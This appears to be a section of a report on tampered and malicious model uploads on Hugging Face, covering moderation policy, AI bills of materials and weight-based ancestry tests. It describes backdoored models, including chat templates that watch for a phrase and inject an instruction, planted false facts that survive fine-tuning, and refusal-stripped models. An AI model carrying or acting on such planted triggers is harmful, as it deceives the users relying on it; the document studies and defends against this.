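A large company could afford the reviews in the last row, but an attacker would get some downloads before anyone looked. Both of Mir2k's models would have crossed the 200-download threshold, but the fake Qwen2 model from March would have stayed below it. Inflated download counts, like those of the fake Privacy Filter, would only trigger the review sooner.

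### What the rules forbid

Malware is an easy case for Hugging Face's moderators because the company's content policy forbids it. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an analysis by a site that tracks companies' terms, says that Hugging Face can remove content or suspend accounts, and that users can complain by email. As ConductAtlas reproduces it, the policy forbids content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and anything that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. It also forbids cryptomining and rewarding people for likes, so the Pluto Security campaign broke several rules.

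The company can also act case by case on risks its list doesn't cover. ConductAtlas notes that the policy sets no notice period before a suspension and no deadline for answering complaints. A user suspended over a false alarm loses access to all their models, not just the suspicious one.

Hugging Face also bans impersonation without consent, but it has enforced the ban unevenly. In an older case, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reported that a co-founder cited the ban when removing a model that imitated China's president, while similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. The ban also seems to cover accounts that pose as companies, and Hugging Face did disable PoisonGPT.

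These rules are less suited to a model with an edited fact. If someone publishes a slightly altered Qwen model under their own name, they aren't impersonating anyone, and the model neither contains nor generates malicious code. Moderators could act case by case, but someone would first have to notice the edit.

Models edited to remove refusals raise a different issue because their uploaders advertise the edit. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 models on the hub in July with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", about 0.2% of all its models. The hub's policy forbids models designed for attacks, but a model that answers every question isn't necessarily designed for them.

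In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, that had "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its name. The same uploader's other unrestricted models stayed up, as did models from other accounts that openly advertised their use in cyberattacks. The company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it treated the models differently.

Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering finished models to everyone makes it easier. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, replied that the edit only makes a model answer questions. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped make the technique possible, said he felt torn. Woodward's point is strongest for people who lack the skill or hardware to edit a large model,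 and weaker for small models, because free tools can edit them.

An accurate "abliterated" tag is useful to users worried about tampering. But all five models in the Malspark case were presented as uncensored. People who want such models can rarely get them from the original publisher, so they usually have to trust strangers, and attackers evidently know this.

### Takedowns and re-uploads

Hugging Face seems to act quickly once somebody reports malware. It disabled the AI agent's repositories on the day they appeared. The five Malspark models were all still online when Düzgün published on 27 November, and Faisal reported a day later that the hub had disabled them. The larger problem is the delay before anyone reports the malware. Pluto Security's attacker had been active since September, and in all these campaigns the reports came from outside researchers.

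Removing accounts doesn't keep attackers away for long. After Pluto Security complained, Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts from the first wave, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. Hugging Face later blocked the most popular fake, though a copy from another account was still available at the end of October. A hub can block exact copies by their hashes, but an attacker can evade the block by changing a single byte.

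Malicious uploads also come from older accounts. The Hacker News reports that most of the 175 Hugging Face accounts in the fake-cheat campaign were created in 2025 and that some appeared to be hijacked. A rule that trusted older accounts more would have helped those attackers.

Moderators can be slower to act on offensive or abusive content than on malware. In July 2025, journalists sent Hugging Face a list of models for making sexual deepfakes, and it removed only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

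Other hubs have different rules, and users can exploit the differences. Civitai, a site for image models, banned models of real people in 2025 after pressure from payment companies. Its users then moved thousands of them to Hugging Face with a batch-upload program, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported. ModelScope faces much the same technical risks as Hugging Face. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the platforms where loading a model can run untrusted code. ModelScope's cooperation in the Pluto Security case shows that it removes malware on request, but is little evidence of how it would treat a disputed model.

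### What a hub could change

Several of the 2026 attacks left clues that a hub could find from file sizes, headers and templates alone, without running anything:

| Upload | Clue |
|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2 model, March | 10 kilobytes in place of hundreds of megabytes |
| "qwen2-tiny" in the Pluto Security case | Python code but no model |
| The AI agent's second model | Python code but no weights |
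| Mir2k's GGUF files | Extra bytes after the last tensor |
| timdedid's GGUF files | A template that searches for a phrase and adds an instruction |
| A model with one edited fact | None |

A hub should check whether uploads contain model weights, since this takes very little effort. Attackers would adapt, for example by including a real model with their script, but the check would still catch the simplest attacks. Some legitimate repositories also lack weights, so holding flagged uploads for review would be better than deleting them.

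Holding every upload until the automated scans finish would delay publication by a few minutes and prevent people from downloading files that no scanner has examined. It wouldn't have stopped the Pluto Security campaign, whose files the scanners passed. Having a person approve every upload is unrealistic. Reviewing 6,600 new repositories a day at ten minutes each would take about 220 full-time reviewers, who still couldn't see an edit in the weights.

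It would make more sense for a hub to label verified derivatives than unverified ones. A label for unverified derivatives would be easy to add but probably useless. None of the 198 popular GGUF repositories that Liu and Tsai examined recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the conversion, so nearly every converted model would carry the label and users would learn to ignore it. The hub already has the original weights, so it could repeat conversions itself, starting with the most popular files, and label those that match exactly.

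Comparing tensors is practical even across the whole hub. Faisal reports 226,310 GGUF repositories containing 2.56 petabytes of weights. One machine hashing a gigabyte per second would process them in about a month, and thirty machines would take about a day. The hashes would show which uploads are exact copies of each other and which supposed copies differ. To check whether a quantized file came from the right original, someone would also have to rebuild the file from that original and compare the hashes.

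Requiring verified accounts would make it harder for banned uploaders to return. The attacker behind the 31 fake repositories would have needed seven convincing identities. But attackers could get around the rule by hijacking verified accounts, and the rule would drive out people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Verification would give others someone to hold responsible for an upload, but it would provide no evidence about the weights.

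The hub could also run each derivative and its claimed base model on the same prompts and compare the answers. This would catch crude attacks. Mir2k's models printed a suspicious command in every answer after 26 November, so a single prompt would have exposed them. Like any benchmark, this comparison could miss a small edit or a rare trigger.

How often comparing an upload with its base model raises false alarms depends on what the uploader claims to have done. An honest fine-tune should behave differently from its base, so a difference means little. If the uploader claims only to have converted or quantized the model, it should give nearly the same answers as the base, and a large difference deserves a closer look. *4M Models Scanned* reports that Protect AI scanned the files of four million models for exploits. Running models takes far more compute than scanning their files, so hubs would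 have to reserve the comparison for popular derivatives.

Any of these measures needs to preserve the benefits of open uploading. Most publishers release full-precision weights, and volunteers make the smaller files that ordinary computers can run, often within days. A hub that let only approved organisations upload would stop most of that work. This would mainly hurt hobbyists, students and researchers in small institutions, and would have little effect on large companies. Security research would suffer too. Düzgün could scan every public model because anyone can download them, and researchers also need somewhere to share deliberately altered models.

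Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* defends openness on condition that the community helps to police it. The company lets users flag models and encourages uploaders to document them and tag unsuitable ones. This works for problems that people can see, but badly for an edit that its victims don't notice. The case for open uploading is therefore strongest if the hub adds its own checks for the small number of models that most people download. Strict rules can also lead users to move their models to places with less supervision, as Civitai's users did.

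Hugging Face may soon have a new owner with its own interest in these decisions. In September 2026, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed to buy it for $12.9 billion (Euronews, *Nvidia to buy open-source AI hub Hugging Face for $12.9bn*, 2026). The US Justice Department has since asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control over a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (*DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026). As of 4 December, the companies still hoped to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) describes a plan to keep the hub independent.

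Nvidia could pay for more checking, and it already signs the models in its own catalogue. But it also publishes models that compete with others on the hub. If Hugging Face marks some derivatives as verified and others as suspicious, rival publishers will want to know that Nvidia's models go through the same tests.

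## Reading declared ancestry and AI bills of materials

A hub can compare a derivative with its base model only if it knows which model the base is. On Hugging Face, it relies on the uploader to name the parent in the model card. The card is a text file with a block of settings at the top, which for a quantized copy of a Qwen model might look like this:

```yaml
license: apache-2.0
base_model: Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct
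base_model_relation: quantized
```

The uploader of a merged model lists several parents. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the hub infers whether a model is a fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantized version unless the uploader specifies it. The hub shows the parent on the model's page and lets users find every model that declares the same parent. Users can follow these links to trace a model's ancestors and descendants.

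The hub builds this tree from the parent that each derivative's uploader declares. The documentation describes no step at which the parent's publisher approves a derivative, so being listed among Qwen's derivatives is not an endorsement, and an attacker can get a model listed there by typing a single line. Even an honest declaration is imprecise, because it contains an account name and a model name but no commit or hash. If the publisher later replaces the weights, or a stranger takes over an abandoned name, the link leads to weights the derivative didn't come from.

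### How often the parent is missing

More than 60% of the models on Hugging Face document no parent, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a report on a tool that tests ancestry. The figure comes from an earlier study by Horwitz and colleagues, who had to inspect the largest groups of related models by hand to fill in missing values. Some of the models without a documented parent were trained from scratch and have none to declare, so the share of derivatives without a declared parent must be lower than the share of all models, but it is unclear by how much.

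Hugging Face lets uploaders leave out a model's parent. It doesn't require a model card, and its *Annotated Model Card Template* marks the parent as optional. Other people sometimes add the parent later. In *Add base_model metadata*, for example, a Hugging Face employee proposed the missing line for someone else's model, and the owner accepted it. The company also asked volunteers to propose such additions. A volunteer who wasn't involved in making the model probably has to infer the parent from the model's name and description, so the entry may be wrong if those are vague or inaccurate.

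Listing the wrong parent model is worse than listing none, because it gives the user false confidence. Nobody checks the parent field, and people misrepresent where their models come from. Bin Adil and Aamir recall that in June 2024 the Llama3-V project turned out to be substantially copied from another team's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

### What an AI bill of materials contains

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. Software companies use these lists to track the code they get from others. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) identifies two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, in its *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). Both formats now have fields for AI models.

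CycloneDX treats a model as a component of the type "machine-learning-model" and nests its details inside it. SPDX lists models, datasets and files separately and connects them with named relationships, such as "A descendantOf B". The table gives the main fields, based on CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* and SPDX's *RelationshipType*:

| Information | CycloneDX | SPDX |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | `pedigree.ancestors` | `descendantOf` |
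| Training data | `datasets`, which points to a separate data component | `trainedOn` |
| Test results or test data | `quantitativeAnalysis` | `testedOn` |
| Tool that made the model | A linked "formulation" record | `usesTool` |
| Files that went into and came out of a conversion | The same formulation record | `hasInput`, `hasOutput` |

SPDX can describe a quantization quite precisely, with the full-precision weights and the importance matrix as inputs, the GGUF file as the output, and llama.cpp as the tool. In CycloneDX, the "tools" in the record's header are the programs that wrote the record, not the ones that made the model.

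A name alone identifies a component poorly. CycloneDX's example for a speech model lists its ancestor's name, version number and two links, but no hash. A better record adds the SHA-256 hash of each file and a package URL, a standard identifier that can include the exact commit on Hugging Face. The author can then sign the whole record, much as a publisher signs a model's files.

Few people will write such a record by hand. In October, SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) introduced Pitloom, a program that builds SPDX records from the metadata inside model files, including safetensors. JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog* describes a commercial product that collects metadata from the model's source, lets users edit some of the fields and exports the result in either format. These programs save work, but they copy what the uploader wrote, so a false parent on a model card can end up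 in an official-looking record with no new evidence for it.

### A record for a quantized fine-tune

Suppose a company called Example Ltd fine-tunes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to read invoices. It publishes the result at full precision, together with a 4-bit GGUF version and the settings used to make it. A short CycloneDX record for the 4-bit file could look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

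```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "publisher": "Example Ltd",
      "name": "invoice-reader-7b-Q4_K_M",
      "version": "1.0",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "5be0c1..." }],
      "licenses": [{ "license": { "id": "Apache-2.0" } }],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [{
          "type": "machine-learning-model",
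          "name": "invoice-reader-7b-f16",
          "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "e27a94..." }],
          "pedigree": {
            "ancestors": [{
              "type": "machine-learning-model",
              "name": "Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct",
              "purl": "pkg:huggingface/Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct@4d0f1b..."
            }]
          }
        }],
        "notes": "Quantized with llama.cpp, settings in BUILD.txt"
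      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": { "datasets": [{ "ref": "invoices" }] },
        "quantitativeAnalysis": {
          "performanceMetrics": [{ "type": "accuracy", "value": "94%" }]
        },
        "considerations": { "technicalLimitations": ["None known"] }
      }
    },
    { "bom-ref": "invoices", "type": "data", "name": "Invoices, 2025" }
  ]
}
```

A reader can check some of these fields using public files. Only Example Ltd can check others, because the evidence is private. A few are assertions that the record gives no way to test.

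| Field | Who can check it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the 4-bit file | The reader | Hash the download and compare |
| Full-precision parent | The reader | Repeat the quantization with the published settings |
| Qwen commit | The reader | Look it up in Qwen's repository |
| Fine-tuning started from that commit | Only the maker | Nobody else saw the training |
| Training data | Only the maker | The invoices are private |
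| Accuracy of 94% | Only the maker | So are the test invoices |
| Publisher's name | Mere assertion | Anyone can type it, though a signature would make it checkable |
| Licence | Mere assertion | The reader can look up Qwen's licence, but not Example Ltd's right to use the invoices |
| No known limitations | Mere assertion | Example Ltd may never have looked for any |

The second row depends on Example Ltd publishing enough about the quantization, and Liu and Tsai found that almost nobody does. Publishing the invoices wouldn't make the training data fully checkable either, because nobody could repeat the training exactly. Tests on the weights can provide evidence about the base model without relying on the record.

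### How a false parent passes every format check

Suppose the engineer at Example Ltd had started from a stranger's copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that contained one false fact, but had entered Qwen's original as the parent. The engineer might have lied, or might have believed the copy was identical to the original.

The record's link between the Qwen commit and the fine-tune is false, but a format checker would accept the record because it tests only whether the required fields are present and contain the right kind of value. The reader's own checks would also succeed, since the 4-bit file has the stated hash, the quantization can be repeated, and the Qwen commit exists. Qwen may even have signed that commit. The edited fact has probably survived the fine-tune, which was only about invoices.

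SPDX's rules for AI records are no stricter about ancestry. According to SPDX's *AI*, a record that conforms to the AI profile needs two extra entries for each model: the licence declared for the model and the licence that the record's author believes applies. A record can therefore conform even if it names a false parent or no parent at all.

Signing the record doesn't make it true, and CISA treats accuracy and completeness as outside the scope of its guidance. Someone other than the model's maker may have written the record. CoSAI recommends reading every signed record as a claim attributed to a specific identity, such as "model X came from process P with inputs I, as attested by identity A". If the claim proves false, users can stop trusting A. This gives a well-known company a good reason to be honest, but it hardly affects an anonymous uploader who can open another account.

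Software can at least catch careless errors. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) presents a prototype that gathers information about a model from sources such as Hugging Face, GitHub and the model's user guides, and points out conflicts between them. It would probably flag two pages that named different licences, but it can't detect a false parent if the uploader gives the same one everywhere.

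### What honest records are good for

Most people who publish derivatives have no reason to lie about the parent model. Their records are useful when someone finds a fault in a base model. A company with 200 AI products and a record for each can search for the faulty commit and list the affected products within seconds. Without records, its engineers would have to ask each team or examine each product. Converted and fine-tuned copies don't share the original's hash, so the company can find them only through the ancestor field.

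The search fails if one link in the chain is missing. Suppose each uploader independently declares the parent model 40% of the time. A product three steps from the faulty base would then have a complete chain only about 6% of the time (0.4³). With a 90% declaration rate, that would rise to 73%. Records are therefore much more useful within a company that can require them at every step than across a hub.

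CISA also wants the list to be complete enough that a recipient can conclude a product is safe from a particular fault when the faulty component isn't listed. It therefore asks authors to mark missing information as either unknown or deliberately withheld. Otherwise, an empty ancestor field could mean that the model has no parent, that the author doesn't know the parent, or that the author would rather not name it.

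Declared ancestry also helps with licences, because the reader can often check a model's licence against its parent's page. Alibaba released the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but the 3-billion-parameter one under a research licence that excludes commercial use. If a derivative declares the smaller model as its parent and Apache 2.0 as its licence, a user who follows the link to the parent will see the conflict before building a product on the derivative. A program can make the same comparison for thousands of models.

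### Who has to keep such records

Most of the official guidance is voluntary. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements for AI bills of materials in collaboration with the European Commission. The list covers seven areas, including models, datasets and security. It recommends hashes for models and datasets and a signature from the record's author. But it puts a model's lineage in the general description, along with capabilities and limitations, where software can't easily search for it. Another field can record that one component derives from another, though. The group acknowledges that a bill of materials is not enough without a connection to tools that track known vulnerabilities.

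CISA and its partners published their list for all software in July. It replaces a 2021 version and adds hashes, licences and signatures. It applies to AI systems because they are software, but adds no fields specific to AI and creates no legal duties.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) is a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards. It describes a chain of signed statements from the training data through quantization to each answer the model gives. Liu and Tsai point out that the chain includes hashes of the source weights, the quantized file and the quantization program, but not the importance matrix. It also allows a certain amount of error in each layer, and a targeted edit could stay within that limit. The proposal is one person's draft and is not binding. The March version was due to expire on 2 October unless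 a newer one replaced it.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a bill of materials in their technical documentation, as CISA notes. Under the original timetable, this duty starts in December 2027. It applies to companies that sell such products in the EU, not to hobbyists who upload free models. Manufacturers don't have to publish the list, so their customers may never see it. It is also unclear how much of a model's ancestry the list must include, because lawmakers wrote the requirement with software components in mind.

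The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as Alibaba or OpenAI, to document them. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, models under free and open licences are exempt unless the provider makes money from them or they pose a systemic risk. Providers of exempt models must still publish a summary of their training data.

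People who modify a model rarely have any duties under these rules. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a modifier counts as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, the modifier must document only the changes and the new training data. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Since computation grows with the amount of text, a modifier would have to train the 7-billion-parameter model on roughly 6 trillion more tokens to reach the threshold. A fine-tune on 100 million tokens would use about 1/60,000 of that amount.

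Modifiers who don't know how much computation the original model took can use a fixed threshold instead. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives it as a third of 10²³ operations for most models and a third of 10²⁵ for the most capable ones. The Commission reasons that this much computation indicates a significant change to the model. But an edit that plants a false fact can take two seconds on a graphics card capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which uses less than a ten-millionth of the lower threshold.

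A lower threshold would impose paperwork on many thousands of volunteers, and an attacker would ignore it. The original model's licence may already require some disclosure. Under Apache 2.0, anyone who distributes modified files must state prominently that they changed them. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires developers who distribute a derived model to start its name with "Llama". These conditions apply however small the change is, but the original publisher can enforce them only after somebody discovers the change.

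## Testing ancestry from the weights themselves

Someone who doubts a model's declared parent can compare the two models' weights. A fine-tuned model keeps most of its parent's weights, while models that started from different random numbers have weights with almost nothing in common. The comparison can show that a model card names the wrong parent, or suggest a parent when the card doesn't name one.

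### Why unrelated models have unrelated weights

Training starts with matrices of random numbers and adjusts them. A layer's hidden units are the entries of the long vector in the middle of its two-step network. Their order is arbitrary because swapping two units in both matrices doesn't change the model's answers, so there is no reason for the hundredth unit to do the same thing in two separately trained models.

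The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for matrices that point in the same direction. For two unrelated random matrices with N entries, it is typically within about 1/√N of 0, which is about 0.0001 for matrices the size of the GPT-J matrix in the moon-landing example.

Sharing a design and training data does little to change this. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, trained two seven-billion-parameter models on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They ran four tests at each of four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens. One of the 16 p-values fell below the usual 5% threshold, about as many as chance would produce. Commercial models train for much longer, but fully trained public models with different starting weights also look unrelated.

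Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only slightly. The weights of Nous-Hermes, a fine-tune of Llama 2, have a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with those of its parent. Zhu and colleagues could still recognise Llemma, a mathematics model, as a descendant of Llama 2 after another 750 billion tokens of training, more than a third of the amount Meta had used for Llama 2.

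Distillation, which trains a new model to imitate another's answers, leaves no such trace because the new model starts from its own random weights.

### From a score to a verdict

A lineage test has three steps:

1. Align the two models, so that each tensor is compared with the one that has the same role.
2. Compute a similarity score.
3. Compute the same score for models known to be unrelated, and check whether the suspect's score lies well outside their range.

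A dispute in South Korea shows what can happen without the third step. In January 2026 the head of Sionic AI accused Upstage of deriving its Solar Open 100B model from Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he cited a 96.8% similarity between parts of the models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the signal between layers.

These weights are mostly positive and cluster around a common value, so they look alike in any two models. If they have mean m and standard deviation s in both models but are otherwise unrelated, their expected cosine is about

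m² / (m² + s²)

When s is a fifth of m, this is already 0.96. Upstage's chief executive showed training logs and checkpoints at a public briefing the next day, Digital Today reported. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* later acknowledged that a shared mean can inflate the score and that the figure needed a baseline from other pairs of models.

Zhu and colleagues found a way to calibrate an ancestry test without collecting other models. They pair each hidden unit in one model with the unit it most resembles in the other. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is a random shuffle, so standard statistics can give the probability of any degree of order arising by chance. Each of the thousands of units pairs with the one in the same position if one model descends from the other.

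On 21 public models with the Llama-7B design, the method identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. The p-values, the probabilities of seeing a result this strong by chance, were too small for the computer to represent. The method also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2 70B.

A thief could defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore built another test that works even when the units have been shuffled or the models have different designs, but it doesn't give exact p-values. It can also compare individual layers, and they used it to identify which layers Meta had taken from Llama 3.1 8B to build the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

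### Removing the structure that all models share

In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) use a different method to resist shuffling. They multiply the two matrices of a layer's two-step network, W_in and W_out, to get a square matrix M = W_out W_in. Shuffling the hidden units with a permutation matrix P turns the product into W_out PᵀP W_in, which still equals M because PᵀP is the identity matrix. Rescaling the units cancels out in the same way.

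Training also gives M a pattern along its diagonal that appears in unrelated models. Thakur and Khoury remove it by computing

R = M − (tr(M) / d) I

where d is the length of the signal, tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries and I is the identity matrix. They call the result, scaled to length one, a centered residual signature. Their program pairs the layers of the two models so that the signatures match as well as possible, then averages the cosines. It reports a relationship if the average exceeds every score that the reference model gets against models known to be unrelated.

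| Comparison | Score |
|---|---|
| Small GPT-2-style models: quantized to 8 or 6 bits | At least 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned for one epoch | 0.980 |
| Pruned, with 30–70% of weights set to zero | At least 0.855 |
| Distilled or independently trained | At most 0.004 |
| Llama 2 7B: Meta's chat version | 0.995 |
| Vicuna, a fine-tune | 0.996 |
| CodeLlama, after much more training | 0.336 |
| Seven unrelated models of the same shape | At most 0.0004 |

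The test made no errors on these models or on 159 pairs of much smaller networks that were not language models. But the GPT-2-style models had only about 30 million parameters, and their 45 test pairs came from three starting models. With only seven unrelated models for comparison, the smallest p-value the method can give for a Llama 2 descendant is 1/8. The large gap between the scores is stronger evidence than that p-value.

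Thakur and Khoury found the diagonal pattern in six families: GPT-2, BERT, Llama 2, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1. This shows that the method could apply to these families, but finding the pattern doesn't test ancestry in all six. They also shuffled the hidden units of public fine-tunes from Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Their score changed by less than one ten-millionth, while ordinary cosine similarity lost more than 93% of its signal.

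On undisguised models, ordinary cosine similarity also separated every related pair from every unrelated one, so the new method's main advantage is its resistance to shuffling and rescaling. It is less secure against someone who retrains the model to lower the score. In one small network, lowering the score to the level of an unrelated model increased the error by only 1.5%. The method also requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same signal length.

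### Identifying the parent with modelDNA

Bin Adil and Aamir designed modelDNA to find a model's parent without downloading the whole model. The program reads about half a million entries from each large matrix, at precomputed positions that are the same in every model of that shape. For a seven-billion-parameter model, it downloads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes.

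The program combines four measurements: the spread of the weights in each layer, the values in small tensors such as the normalization weights, the cosine of the sampled entries, and the largest singular values of some matrices. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its main directions, and shuffling doesn't change them. A statistical model turns the measurements into a probability. The program reports a match at 0.90 or above and leaves cases between 0.50 and 0.90 undecided.

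Bin Adil and Aamir tested 13 models whose makers had documented the parent, giving the program eight candidate parents for each. It ranked the right parent first in all 13 cases. None of 107 unrelated pairs reached the threshold, and the highest scored 0.66, compared with 0.94 for the lowest true pair.

These results are good, but the test set is small. Even if the pairs were independent, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 2.8% given zero errors in 107, and the true success rate could be as low as 79% given 13 successes out of 13, both at 95% confidence. The reference database contains 37 base models, so if errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 1% per comparison would wrongly match about 31% of unrelated models to at least one of them.

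Bin Adil and Aamir left two other models out of the score because they expected the program to abstain. One was SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The program found no match for it, so a "no match" result doesn't prove that a model has no parent.

### Recovering the recipe of a merge

The same samples can reveal the proportions in a merged model, because most merging methods roughly add up the parents' weights in fixed shares. If y is the merged model's sample and x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on are the candidates' samples, the program looks for shares β that satisfy

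y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

Here x₀ is usually the parents' shared base model. Subtracting it is essential because fine-tunes of one base are so alike that the program couldn't otherwise separate their contributions. The remaining differences usually point in distinct directions.

The maker of Monarch-7B had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 for its three parents. The program recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, so the largest error was 0.011. The program still labelled the result "ambiguous", partly because two of the parents were very similar. For NeuralPipe-7B, whose maker had varied the shares from layer to layer, the recovered shares had correlations with the published ones of 0.999 for the attention matrices and 0.970 for the rest.

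Only these two merges had published recipes to compare with. The program also needs a list of candidates that includes the true parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir gave it the grandparents of another model but left out the parent, the program assigned 44% to one grandparent, which reflected shared ancestry rather than a merge recipe.

### Direction, different designs and hidden weights

Similarity scores are usually symmetric, so they don't show which of two models is the parent. *Witness Overlap* (2026) tries to infer this by comparing several members of a model family. In practice, release dates often settle the question.

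Other tests can compare models of different shapes. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) describes one that could compare every pair among 1,000 eight-billion-parameter models in about 17 hours for $30 of computing, not counting downloads. An audit that used this method on Hugging Face models found several whose declared parents may be wrong.

If a company offers a model only as an online service, outsiders can compare only its answers with those of other models. *Forty Questions* (2026) found that Writer's Palmyra X5, which has no declared base, and Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match. This is a reason to ask Writer about the model's origin, but similar answers can also come from distillation or similar training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers statistically exact tests, but they are costly and require the original developer's training data,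 which few companies publish.

### Pangu and Qwen

The best-known dispute over ancestry began on 4 July 2025, when an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) measured the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's attention matrices and compared how it varied across layers. The average correlation between the two models was 0.927, while most pairs among twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

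*Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that the accusers also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code. Huawei replied that it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips and had followed the licences of any open-source code it used. The notice is weak evidence that the weights were copied, since a company can reuse code without reusing the model. Alibaba did not immediately comment. Reuters could not find out who was behind HonestAGI, according to its article *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*.

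The correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests. It is calculated from one number per matrix, so it compares short curves instead of billions of weights. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) applied the same kind of score to a larger collection of models and found that scores for independent models overlapped substantially with those for different-sized models from the same series, even around 0.92. However, Yoon and colleagues had found similar curves in a known case where Alibaba turned an ordinary Qwen model into a mixture-of-experts model, the same kind of conversion they suspected Huawei of making.

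The dispute is unresolved. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, but an archived copy survived, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. Anonymous posts, apparently from inside Huawei, later alleged that staff had continued training competitors' models. When the head of the Pangu project left in 2026, DIGITIMES's *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy* repeated the allegations and Huawei's denial but reported no neutral finding. The correlation is a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove copying.

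### Why a related model may still be an edited one

Even a perfect lineage test would not reveal a small malicious edit. Suppose someone adds an edit E to a matrix W. Let E be orthogonal to W, meaning that their cosine is zero, and let its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, be 1% of W's. The cosine between the original and the edited matrix is then

‖W‖ / √(‖W‖² + ‖E‖²) = 1 / √(1 + 0.01²) ≈ 0.99995

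Bin Adil and Aamir's measurements show how this compares with harmless changes. The last column gives the size of the change relative to the original, assuming that it is orthogonal in every case:

| Changed model or matrix | Cosine with the original | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B | 0.998 | 6.3% |
| Nous-Hermes, a light fine-tune of Llama 2 | 0.9998 | 2.0% |
| One matrix with a 1% edit | 0.99995 | 1.0% |
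| All of GPT-J, with that edit in one matrix | 0.99999945 | 0.1% |

A lineage test can confirm which family a model belongs to, but it can't certify that the model is a faithful copy. The unedited 4-bit copy differs more from its original than the edited matrix does from its original, so a threshold strict enough to reject the edit would also reject nearly every quantized or fine-tuned model. The centered signatures have the same limitation because they average over layers. In a 32-layer model, replacing one layer's two-step network with something unrelated would lower a perfect score only to about 0.97, while CodeLlama, a genuine descendant, scores 0.336.

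### Subtracting the original

Lineage tests are still useful for finding the right original to compare with. Once a user has both models at the same precision, they can subtract one from the other, tensor by tensor. Any tensor with a nonzero difference has changed, however small the change. For a matrix, the difference also gives clues about the method:

```python
d = changed.float() - original.float()
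s = torch.linalg.svdvals(d)
print(d.norm() / original.float().norm())   # size of the change
print(s[:5] / s[0])                        # how many directions it uses
```

If only one matrix differs and the second singular value of the difference is close to zero, someone probably made a rank-one edit like ROME's. The singular values after the first won't be exactly zero, because storing the edited weights in 16 bits adds small rounding errors. Low-rank changes in many matrices suggest a merged adapter, and high-rank changes in nearly every matrix suggest ordinary fine-tuning.

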